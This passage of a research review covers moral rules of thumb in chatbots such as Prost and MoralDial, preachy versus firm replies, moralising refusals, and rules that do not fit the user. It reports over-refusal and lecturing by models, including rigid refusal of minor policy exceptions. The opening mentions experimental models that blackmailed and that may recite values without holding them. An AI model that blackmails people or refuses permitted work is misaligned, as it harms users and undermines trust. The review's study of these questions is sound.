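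A model could learn to recite the text without acting on it. Across the experimental models, those that gave better answers to open questions about the constitution's values also blackmailed less often, which is some evidence against mere recitation. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

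## Whether stating the rule makes replies preachy

A reasoning model can recall a rule without showing it to the user, but the replies Prost was trained on often stated the rule to the user. People who have just admitted to a mistake may not want to hear a moral principle from a chatbot. If stating the rule makes a chatbot preachy, that is a reason to train on safe replies alone. No experiment with rules of thumb measured whether people found the replies preachy, so the evidence is indirect.

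### Preachy and firm replies

A reply can disagree with someone without preaching. Suppose a user writes, "I cancelled on my sister at the last minute to go to a concert, and now she's furious. How should I apologise?" A preachy reply might be, "Breaking promises is wrong. You obviously cared more about having fun than about your family. Remember that people should keep their word." This reply states the rule twice, assumes a bad motive, and judges a user who already seems sorry instead of helping with the apology.

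A firm reply might be, "You let her down at short notice, so say that plainly and don't make excuses. Then offer to make it up to her on a day that suits her." This also contains a judgment, but only one, about what the user did, and it gives the user something to do next.

The same words can be preachy in one conversation and reasonable in another. In one ProsocialDialog conversation, a speaker plans to knee people in the face if they kneel during the national anthem, and repeats the plan after the listener objects. The listener answers that "wanting to hurt others is wrong" and that everyone has freedom of speech, which restates both rules for that turn. Lecturing is reasonable here because the speaker plans to assault people.

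A conversation about a prank is harder to defend. The speaker wants to set off a fire alarm as a joke, and the listener calls it a mean way to waste time. The speaker agrees at once, saying "You are right, what the hell am I thinking." Kim and colleagues had told the crowd workers to compliment a speaker who accepts criticism. Instead, this worker warned of serious trouble and explained that false alarms are a crime, disrupt people's lives and waste the fire department's resources.

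The speaker's change of heart is labeled *casual* and has no rule of thumb, so a person wrote the preachiest reply in the conversation without a rule. One conversation proves little, but Kim and colleagues report finding some of the workers' replies overly harsh or accusatory, which is partly why they had other workers proofread them. This happened even though the instructions asked for empathy and kind suggestions, and the workers described themselves as fairly averse to conflict (3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5) and only moderately assertive (2.79). Both versions of Prost learned from these replies.

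### Respect ratings for Prost

The closest thing to a test of preachiness in the 2022 evaluation is the question about respect. Judges saw two replies and chose the one that was "more respectful, kind, and polite towards the other speaker". This was the only one of the five questions on which the version of Prost that writes a rule lost to the response-only version. It did better against the other models:

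| Opponent of Prost with rules | Opponent more respectful | Tie | Prost with rules more respectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prost, reply only | 10.9% | 79.3% | 9.7% |
| DialoGPT, trained on the same data | 11.3% | 72.6% | 16.0% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 12.2% | 69.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3 | 11.0% | 65.4% | 23.7% |

The version with rules lost to the response-only version by too small a margin to mean much. If each of the 400 test conversations received one vote, the response-only version won about 44 and the version with rules about 39. Two equally respectful chatbots would differ by at least this much about two thirds of the time. With three independent votes per conversation, they would still do so more than a third of the time.

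The version with rules also won on the question of which reply was "more engaged, inquisitive, or empathetic", by 16.4% to 12.7%. If stating the rules had made the chatbot scold people, it should have done worse on this question.

Still, the respect question would miss a lot of preaching, because a reply can be kind and polite throughout while lecturing. The judges were also onlookers. GPT-3 had written the remarks that the chatbots were answering, so nobody in the experiment was being criticized. An onlooker who disapproves of a prank may enjoy seeing the prankster corrected.

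### Prost on offensive Reddit comments

Kim and colleagues also tested Prost on ToxiChat, the collection of Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues had labelled for *Just Say No*. Neither version of Prost had trained on it. One classifier labelled each reply as agreeing with the comment, disagreeing with it or neutral, and another labelled it as offensive or not. A third check searched the replies for words and phrases on a list of toxic terms.

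| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Contains listed words | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost, rule and reply | 4.6% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| Prost, reply only | 7.3% | 14.8% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3 | 18.6% | 11.2% | 26.6% | 41.0% |
| BlenderBot 1 | 24.2% | 14.0% | 7.8% | 19.6% |

Writing a rule made Prost disagree with offensive comments more than twice as often, but it also tripled the share of replies that the classifier called offensive. Most of the percentages for the two versions of Prost correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 150, so Kim and colleagues probably scored about 150 replies from each. That would make 29 offensive replies with rules and 9 without, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

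They attribute this to the classifier misreading disagreement as offence. A sentence such as "It's not right to think gays are animals" rejects an insult but contains its words, and language models of the time handled negation badly. In support, they found that negation words such as "not" and "never" appeared in 88% of the outputs with rules and 72% of those without.

The table gives this explanation some further support. The version with rules agreed with only 4.6% of the comments, but 19.3% of its replies were flagged as offensive. If the stance classifier was right, at least three quarters of the flagged replies therefore disagreed with the comment or stayed neutral. BlenderBot 1 had almost the same share of offensive replies but agreed with the speaker five times as often, so the offence score alone doesn't show whether a reply endorses bigotry or criticises it.

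The word list supports the explanation too. It only checks whether a phrase occurs, so it flags a reply that repeats a prejudice in order to reject it.

The negation count is weaker evidence because it can't distinguish polite disagreement from scolding. Scolding replies also use many negations, such as "You shouldn't say that" and "That's not okay". Some of the flagged replies could have been rude to the speaker, which would be a real fault.

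Another possible problem is that the classifiers scored the written rule together with the reply. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher offence score to "responses and RoTs" (rules of thumb) that disapprove of the comment. If the rule was scored too, it would have added a sentence of disapproval to every output that had one, making the figures for disagreement, offence and negation too high for the reply itself.

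Reading the flagged replies would settle most of this, and if there really were only 38 of them, it would take an afternoon. A reader who sees the whole thread could decide whether each reply insults a group, insults the speaker or merely rejects the comment, and whether it says anything beyond the rejection. Running the classifier on pairs of sentences that differ only in stance, such as an insult and its denial, would also show how often it confuses them. Kim and colleagues report neither check.

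Even if the classifier was wrong every time, repeating an insult isn't the best way to reject it, because someone who belongs to the insulted group has to read it again. A reply can object to a comment without restating it, for instance by asking the speaker what prompted it.

### More moral sentences in MoralDial

Sun and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when crowd workers chatted about any topic they liked with the original BlenderBot and with the version trained on MoralDial's arguments about morals. The workers marked whether each of the chatbot's sentences made sense, was specific to the conversation, and embodied morality. If a sentence embodied morality, they also estimated how many people would accept its moral position, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

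| Average rating | BlenderBot | With MoralDial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embodies morality (0 or 1) | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Acceptance of the moral position (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 3.55 |
| Sentence makes sense (0 or 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sentence is specific (0 or 1) | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Sun and colleagues count the first row as an improvement and suggest that the chatbot may have internalised morality. The rise in acceptance is clearly good, because a chatbot that takes moral positions should take ones that people can live with. The rise in the number of moral sentences is harder to judge. Training cut the share of sentences with no moral content from 37% to 14%. A developer would want that in a conversation about whether to kill someone for money, but a partner who takes a moral position in six sentences out of seven would be tiring in a conversation about films or lunch.

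The "moral" label may be broad. The original BlenderBot scored 0.63 without any moral training, so the workers probably counted ordinary kindness as moral, or steered the conversations towards right and wrong. If they counted kindness, many of the extra moral sentences could be friendly remarks.

None of the four ratings would show whether a reply is preachy. A preachy reply can make sense and be specific to the conversation, so the steady scores for both only show that the training didn't damage the chatbot's general ability. MoralDial's automatic agreement score doesn't measure preachiness either. The workers should also have been asked whether the moral point was called for.

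In MoralDial's training conversations, the chatbot states a rule only when asked for a reason, which should have reduced the risk of preachiness. But the human ratings suggest that the chatbot often talked about morality at other times too. The rewritten answers may be one source, since many already include a reason, as in Sun and colleagues' example: "I won't kill anyone because killing people is wrong."

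### Lecturing and grovelling without rules

Replies can have the wrong tone even when no rule is stated. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, collected conversations, with no rules involved, in which one person says something unsafe, the other objects, and the first responds gracefully. Chatbots trained only on these conversations became overly apologetic. Much as with preaching, the model learned a tone that suits one situation and used it everywhere.

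To fix this, they mixed ordinary friendly conversation into the training. The resulting chatbots still apologised reliably when somebody objected to a remark, but they did not apologise too much in normal conversation, and people still rated them as engaging. Kim and colleagues took the same precaution when training Prost. The balance of the training data can therefore affect a chatbot's manner, whether or not the chatbot writes rules.

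The models that Meade and colleagues compared in 2023 also gave judgmental replies without a rule in their input. The fine-tuned OPT model called for an "intervention", which judges the speaker and assumes a problem that needs treatment, without offering an argument. Its training data included ProsocialDialog, though, so it may have picked up the tone from replies that people wrote from rules.

A better example is Director, a method that uses a safety classifier to make toxic words less likely as the model writes. Meade and colleagues trained it on comments labelled for toxicity, without rules of thumb. When a speaker claimed that Chinese people will cheat at anything, the Director model answered, "Your opinion is quite wrong." The reply rejects the claim without explaining why, since the model had learned what to avoid but little about what to say instead.

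### Moral judgment in refusals by current models

Refusals from newer models still tend to be judgmental towards the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models from six families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, and classified the refusals by drawing on research into how people say no. People usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge or an excuse, because refusing can embarrass the person who asked.

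The models declined 77% of the time. Li and colleagues sorted these replies by the reason given:

| Reason for the refusal | Share | Where the responsibility falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% | On the user's request |
| None | 23% | – |
| Policy: the model's rules don't allow it | 6% | On the developer's rules |
| Capacity: the model isn't able to do it | 1% | On the model |

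Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, a much older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. None of the models hedged, and only 3% of refusals put an explanation before the "no". Models released in early 2024 by OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those released by early 2026 apologised in 0% to 4%.

The models offered help in many of these refusals rather than just scolding. They proposed a different topic or task in 55% of cases and gave some safer information or guidance in 39%.

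The researchers counted several features of preachy replies. A *negative stance* presents the request as wrong. A *normative suggestion* proposes something else as the morally better choice. A *statement of principle* gives a general moral principle without adapting it to the conversation, which amounts to reciting a rule of thumb to the user. Human coders and the judge model, GPT-5.5, agreed well on negative stance (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well on statements of principle (0.65) and normative suggestions (0.59). The features can therefore be used to measure moralising tone, but the count of negative stances is the most reliable.

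In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the models showed the most empathy and made the fewest negative judgments, but about 40% of their refusals still presented the request as wrong. This is a problem because people who are suicidal or self-harming often already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude.

Sympathy can be judgmental too. Asked for a tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern treats the user as ill and may provoke people as much as open condemnation does. The suspicion was reasonable given the request, but the same reply would insult a novelist.

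These results are limited because all the requests were harmful, which made some disapproval appropriate, and because the ethical category includes even calm remarks that something could hurt people. Li and colleagues also analysed only the models' text and did not ask users how they felt about it.

The study shows that models can moralise without a rule of thumb in the prompt. Four of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which allows a rough check on whether an extra written step before the answer makes the tone worse. On average, the features of the refusals differed by only 2 percentage points between the two modes. Qwen3-32B was an exception, with normative suggestions rising from 48% to 61% and ethical reasons from 75% to 83% when it used reasoning. Reasoning isn't the same as writing a rule, but if thinking about right and wrong beforehand always made replies preachier, the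 other models should have shown it too.

### How users react to refusals

Users dislike refusals in general, which makes it hard to tell how much they dislike being lectured. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a user study from 2025, compared several ways of declining a request and reported that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The 599 participants each rated 18 answers from an AI system, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, the system also refused to answer rarely, often or never, with or without an explanation.

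The explanations in that experiment were about knowledge, for example that the system had found conflicting information, and contained no judgment of the person asking. On moral explanations, Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pasch, which found that users rated ethics-based refusals substantially lower than standard responses. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of being refused from the effect of being given a moral reason. A fair test would compare two refusals that differ only in the reason, such as "That could get someone hurt" and "I don't have reliable information on that".

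Satisfaction is also a doubtful measure of a chatbot that is meant to push back. Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Cheng and colleagues had already found that people trust a sycophantic chatbot more than one that disagrees with them. A user who gives a low rating may dislike being lectured or may just dislike being told "no", so a developer who trains on such ratings could remove firm replies along with preachy ones.

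### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written guidance against lecturing. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked among the familiar faults of over-cautious models, along with adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. The reply about the concert has similar faults.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has included an instruction that refusals should be short and never preachy. The October 2025 version also limits how much the company imposes on users. It ranks its instructions by authority and puts as many as possible at the lowest rank, where a hint from the context is enough to override them, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

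In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The remark is about obedience, not tone, but a chatbot that answers every confession with a rule raises the same worry on a smaller scale.

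Some changes to OpenAI's products follow this guidance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the Model Spec's refusal style to safe completions in September 2025. In October it added guidance that models should acknowledge the feelings of users with delusions or mania without reinforcing false beliefs. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which OpenAI says reflected user feedback. The latest Model Spec revision in the notes, from August 2026, mainly covers other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

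Written guidance hasn't yet removed the preachy tone. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's refusals became more judgmental between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, though they also redirected users to other help more often. Part of the change comes from giving reasons for refusals, which users want. GPT-4o mostly refused without a reason, and a model that starts to explain why it refuses harmful requests will often give moral reasons.

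### Having a rule or voicing it

Replies seem to sound preachy mostly because they state the rule. Prost writes the rule as a separate string before the reply, so it doesn't have to repeat the rule in the reply. It learned to repeat it from crowd workers who often put the rule into their replies. Canary's rules reached GPT-3 in a prompt that had Speaker 2 "trying to gently explain" the rule, which is practically an instruction to state it. A developer could still give the model the rule but change the prompt so that the speaker believes the rule and wants to help, or drop training replies that share too many words with their rules.

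A rule about the chatbot's own manner can make its replies less preachy. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, a grader checks replies against an explicit rule, and judgmental refusals get a lower score. Rules of thumb are riskier because they concern the user's conduct. A model given "It is wrong to scare your children" needs some skill to turn that verdict into a question or a suggestion.

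Having a rule does some harm when none is needed. Canary sometimes flagged casual remarks as troubling, and a reply based on a rule for such a remark will correct someone who did nothing wrong, however tactfully. Better wording won't fix that. The chatbot needs to be able to conclude that no rule applies, which is the purpose of the *casual* label.

A direct test would give much stronger evidence on whether stating the rule makes replies preachy. A researcher could have one current model answer the same people in three ways: without a rule, with a rule it must not state, and with a rule it states once. The people should describe real quarrels of their own, as participants did for Cheng and colleagues, so that the criticism is aimed at them. They would rate how lectured they felt, and the researcher would also record whether they were willing to make amends, because a version that never disagreed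 with them might get the best ratings.

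## Replies built on the wrong rule

A tactful reply can still be bad if the rule behind it doesn't fit the conversation. In ProsocialDialog, the person who wrote each reply also picked its rule, so the dataset has hardly any examples of replies that ignore a bad rule. A model trained on it will usually follow a rule even if it is irrelevant to the conversation, sensible but wrong for this speaker, or from a community whose norms the speaker doesn't share.

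### Irrelevant and needless rules

The best rule generator for the Moral Integrity Corpus wrote irrelevant rules nearly 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that Canary, another rule generator, sometimes marked casual talk as needing caution or even human intervention. Judges liked GPT-3's replies less when they were based on irrelevant or random rules instead of Canary's.

Needless rules are probably more common in real use than in tests. Workers labeled 42% of the troubling speaker's turns *needs caution*, whereas most messages to a public chatbot are harmless. A hypothetical detector might flag 90% of troubling messages and 5% of casual ones. If half of 1,000 messages are troubling, it flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly. If only 20 are troubling, it flags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, so almost three quarters of the resulting rules are unnecessary.

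On six collections of ordinary conversation, the version of Prost that writes rules scored within half a point of the response-only version on F1, so needless rules can't have spoiled many replies there. But Prost had trained on the same six collections, and ordinary talk about a divorce or an illness is probably harder to recognise as harmless.

Another remedy is to show the model some bad rules during training, as Gupta and colleagues did with random guidelines for friendly chat. If a random guideline *r′* replaces the right one, *r*, in a share ε of the examples, training on average lowers

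L = −(1 − ε) log p(u | r, c) − ε log p(u | r′, c)

The second term falls only if the model can write a good reply without help from the guideline, so the model learns to rely on the conversation when the guideline doesn't fit.

With ε at 20%, the judges rated replies sensible three more times out of 300, but said they followed the guideline 16 fewer times, a fall of 5.3 points. Some of that fall was intended, because the model should ignore a bad guideline. But judges had found only 4.7% of the retrieved guidelines irrelevant, which can't quite account for all of it.

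Gupta and colleagues also varied the share of random guidelines and the score that a guideline needed before the chatbot could use it. Classifiers rated the replies:

| Random guidelines in training | Makes sense (cut-off 90%) | Follows guideline (cut-off 90%) | Makes sense (cut-off 98%) | Follows guideline (cut-off 98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 84.0% | 81.9% |
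| 20% | 85.4% | 72.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| 33% | 84.1% | 71.4% | 84.8% | 77.0% |

Without random guidelines, raising the cut-off from 90% to 98% increased the share of sensible replies by 5.8 points and reduced guideline-following by 2.4 points. Training on 20% random guidelines at the 90% cut-off increased sensible replies by 7.3 points but reduced guideline-following by 14.5. Choosing rules more carefully therefore reduced guideline-following much less than teaching the model to distrust them, although a strict cut-off leaves more conversations with no guideline.

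In one test conversation, a speaker says they lost most of their friends because they had children, and that this showed them who would stay. The retrieved guideline was to tell people who rely on friends that you owe your own friend for everything. The model without the extra training said it owed a friend, while the model with it answered, "I'm glad to hear that! I have a lot of friends too." Gupta and colleagues count this as an improvement because the reply draws on both the conversation and the guideline, but it sounds tactless to someone who has just described losing friends.

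Random guidelines are usually off topic, so training on them teaches the model to spot rules that are obviously out of place and gives it little practice with rules that are on topic but wrong.

### A sensible rule for the wrong person

One ProsocialDialog conversation begins with a speaker who wants to cut ties with a grandmother and an aunt. The rule for this turn is that families should try to work out their problems, and the listener asks why the speaker wants to cut ties. The speaker answers, "They cut me out of their lives after I had an abortion."

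The worker's next rules were "You should try to reconcile family differences" and a similar one. The reply follows them closely. The phrase "Although you feel they cut you out" recasts something the relatives did as something the speaker feels. The reply adds that reconciliation is still possible and ends, "Family should always be there for one another no matter what."

Many people who fall out with relatives would welcome that advice. Here, though, the grandmother and the aunt broke the rule, and the listener recites it to the person they rejected.

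The speaker then calls the relatives the worst people and says they threw the speaker out onto the streets. This time the rules are "It's ok to be upset when someone's hurt you" and "It's good to try to forgive others." The reply opens with "I am sorry they treated you so horribly", which accepts the speaker's account. It still recommends forgiveness, but as a way for the speaker to move on, and it acknowledges that the relatives might not deserve it.

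The rule about being upset fits the change in tone well, but it may not be the only cause. The speaker had also revealed more, so both the rule *r* and the conversation *c* changed between the two replies. A controlled test would keep the conversation fixed and change only the rule. With an invented rule such as "You don't have to stay close to relatives who reject you", the reply to the abortion turn might be, "That must have hurt, and I can see why you want some distance. Who else do you have around you?"

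Kim and colleagues built the collection in a way that makes this kind of mistake likely. Most conversations started from Social Chemistry situations, and the researchers kept situations whose rules judged the person telling the story. They also offered workers the rules already attached to the situation. If this conversation started that way, its candidate rules were written before GPT-3 invented the abortion. The listener's job throughout was to guide the other speaker towards better behaviour, which makes little sense when the other speaker is the one who was wronged.

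The safety labels didn't correct for this. Two of the three workers voted for caution when the speaker mentioned the abortion, but only one did when the speaker mentioned being thrown out. A single vote for intervention would have changed the label, so there can't have been any. The listener never asks whether the speaker has somewhere to live.

A rule can also repeat a misunderstanding from earlier in the conversation. In the DialGuide safety test conversation about people who deserve to suffer, the speaker began by saying they never planned "to call in" to their family on Thanksgiving. The listener took this to mean missing a shift at a family business. The rule of thumb for the later turn was "You should be respectful of family members when you work for them", and the model trained on rules of thumb repeated it almost word for word. If the speaker meant a phone call, the reply is about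 a job they never mentioned.

Language models have been worse than people at deciding when a case is an exception to a general rule. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) gave people and models decisions under a stated policy, such as whether to approve a purchase slightly over a price limit. The models refused far more often, on the grounds that even a minor violation was unacceptable. People refused less often as the breach got smaller, but the models didn't always do so. The study tested early 2025 models on policies that weren't moral rules, so newer chatbots may handle rules of thumb more flexibly. Still, the result is a reason to present a rule to a model as a default that it may set aside.

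### Rules from someone else's community

The rules in ProsocialDialog come from a small and fairly uniform group. Kim and colleagues employed 212 workers and accepted only residents of the United States and Canada, because norms differ between cultures. Of the 85% who answered an optional survey, 73% described themselves as White, 7% as Asian, 6% as Black and 4% as Hispanic. Among these respondents, 62% leaned liberal and 20% conservative, 62% had no religion, and 97% had lived in the United States for more than ten years.

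Kim and colleagues warn that the rules may be unacceptable in other cultures or at other times, and that relying on a crowd can favour majority opinion over the views of marginalised groups. They hoped later researchers would study what happens when a chatbot's rules don't match the user's own norms. The workers' profile doesn't reliably predict any single rule. For example, a mostly liberal and secular group produced the advice to make peace with relatives who had cut someone off over an abortion.

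Even people from the same country can draw different rules from the same exchange. Ziems and colleagues list four for the chatbot that says it smokes marijuana to relax and to help its anxiety:

| Rule of thumb | Does the answer fit it? | What the rule appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| It is bad to use harmful substances. | No | Preventing harm |
| It's okay to try recreational drugs. | Yes | Personal liberty |
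| Breaking the law is wrong. | No | Authority |
| You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works. | Yes | Preventing harm, personal liberty |

If a user gave the same answer, the chatbot's reply would depend largely on which rule it used. With the rule about the law, it would tell the user to stop, while with the rule about treatment, it might ask whether a doctor knows about the anxiety. All four rules are relevant, so a relevance check would not exclude any of them.

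Ziems and colleagues expect the considerations to stay much the same over time while their weights change. That seems right for harm and liberty, but the rule about the law depends on a fact it doesn't include. Canada legalised recreational marijuana in 2018, so the same behaviour can be legal there and illegal across the border.

Political outlook also affects how much weight people give different moral values. In a questionnaire, the corpus's liberal-leaning workers emphasized care and fairness over loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservative-leaning workers valued all five more evenly. Conservative-leaning workers wrote only 22% of the annotations, so the corpus may have fewer rules based on authority than a balanced group would have written. *NormGenesis* builds norms separately for each language, which helps with national differences but not with disagreements within a country.

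### Norms that belong to one group

Groups of friends and colleagues also have their own norms. LoSoNA (June 2026) covers 22 such norms in invented group chats. In some groups, people answer bad news with sarcasm or avoid reassuring anyone about a failure. A general rule about comforting friends would produce the wrong reply in those groups.

Asking the models to fit the group's tone and habits didn't help them follow its unstated rule. They followed it 32.2% of the time on average, compared with 33.2% for an ordinary prompt. Hinting that the group might have a norm raised the average to 46.1%, but the effect varied widely between models. With the hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 18 of the 24 chats it had got wrong and made no new mistakes, while Mistral Medium 3.1 introduced more mistakes than it fixed.

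While developing the test, Winiarek and colleagues found that scores came close to perfect when they told models outright to find similar earlier messages and imitate them. The models could evidently copy a group's manner, but they often didn't decide to do so on their own. This favours a written rule, if a member of the group writes it, because the model then doesn't have to guess that a norm exists. The test's scores may also be somewhat too low, since in a sample of 100 replies, the model that judged them accepted 29 and a human checker accepted 38.

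Two of the same researchers, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), had studied what happens after a model breaks a norm. In *SCENE*, they placed each of six models as the newcomer in 1,000 group chats of up to eight turns. Gemini 3 Flash played the other members, who followed a hidden norm and reacted when the newcomer broke it.

The first measure was whether the newcomer backed down within three turns, for instance by apologising or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84.3% of the reactions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%. The four open-weight models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Direct criticism worked more often than mockery (80.4% compared with 61.4%), which suggests that models often miss an ironic rebuke.

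A model can apologize for breaking a norm without having learned it, so Jacniacki and Bilski checked whether models that had seen more examples of a norm before their first mistake repeated the mistake less often. They used a rank correlation, where −1 would mean that more examples always went with fewer repeated mistakes and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and roughly zero for the other four models. Squaring −0.33 gives about 0.11, so even for Claude Opus 4.7 the number of examples explains only about a tenth of the variation. The measure leaves out chats in which a model never broke the norm, so it may understate how well the stronger models adapt.

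The models often kept their default manner instead of adopting the group's. They complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address but only 64.3% when it used formal address. They also complied more often in groups that wanted long answers (91.3%) than in groups that wanted short ones (81.7%). So even without a written rule, a chatbot's habits favour some groups over others.

Following the group isn't always desirable, because, as Jacniacki and Bilski warn, models that adapt better may also copy a toxic group's behaviour. In a chat where everyone jokes about overdoses, a chatbot needs a rule from outside the group.

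### Whether anyone replaces a bad rule

Leaving out the rules doesn't remove these faults. The response-only version of Prost learned from the same replies, including the one about family always being there, but it doesn't write a separate rule that a reviewer could reject. This is the main argument for explicit rules, which developers can change without retraining the chatbot.

There is good evidence that a trained model will follow a corrected guideline, at least in short conversations with small models. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on guidelines for friendly chat, it still followed 93.9% of the guidelines for safety conversations, as measured by a classifier. A model trained on the safety guidelines followed 96.0%.

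Finding the bad rule is harder because ProsocialDialog has 160,295 distinct rules. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 445 hours, or eleven working weeks.

People can be willing to do this work when the chatbot is their own. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 middle school teachers about an hour to configure and test a classroom chatbot. The teachers wrote its purpose and rules in plain English. Some tested their rules and revised them, while others found the settings confusing and asked for templates.

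The finished chatbots didn't always follow the teachers' rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored their replies, and 19 of the 27 (70.4%) passed, meaning they followed at least most of what the teacher had written. The workshop asked the teachers to write rules, so the study doesn't show whether they would have written them unprompted or returned to them a month later.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. In 2023, participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, the researchers showed 530 of them, from 52 countries, their own statements. 92.0% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, and 46.8% edited it. The average edit changed 121 characters, which the researchers call small, though that is roughly twenty words in a text of two to five sentences. Nearly half of the participants were therefore willing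 to revise their statements, but again the researchers had to prompt them.

The statements also did little to improve the replies. Kirk and colleagues used them, with other information, to write short user profiles for the prompts of Llama models, and also tested prompts that contained only demographic details. People liked the replies from both kinds of personalised prompt less than replies from the same kind of model without them, mainly because the personalised replies were shorter. Models fine-tuned on people's ratings did best but became more sycophantic. A user who wants a chatbot that pushes back may therefore be better off with a rule, even if people rate the resulting replies lower.

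People rarely customise software on their own, because it takes effort and technical knowledge. *Maru* (2026) suggests a way around this. The system it describes generates user interfaces and turned users' ordinary requests into lasting rules, 97% of which arose without users deliberately working on the underlying structure. A chatbot could turn a complaint such as "Stop telling me to call my aunt" into a rule in the same way. The danger is that a user who wants only agreement could remove every rule that makes the chatbot disagree.

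Group decisions would make that harder. *Botender* (2025) lets members of a community on the chat platform Discord propose changes to a bot's instructions, try them on test cases and vote on them. The system generates some of the test cases to provoke discussion, and it keeps every earlier version of the instructions. This suits a shared bot with a few dozen instructions, but a community can't vote on a rule that a generator writes during a private conversation.

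In a private conversation, the user is the only person who knows enough to reject the rule. A chatbot could show the rule and ask whether it applies, but this might sound preachy. In the abortion conversation, it could instead ask, "Would you like to patch things up with them, or would you rather keep your distance?" It could then use the answer to choose a rule before giving advice.
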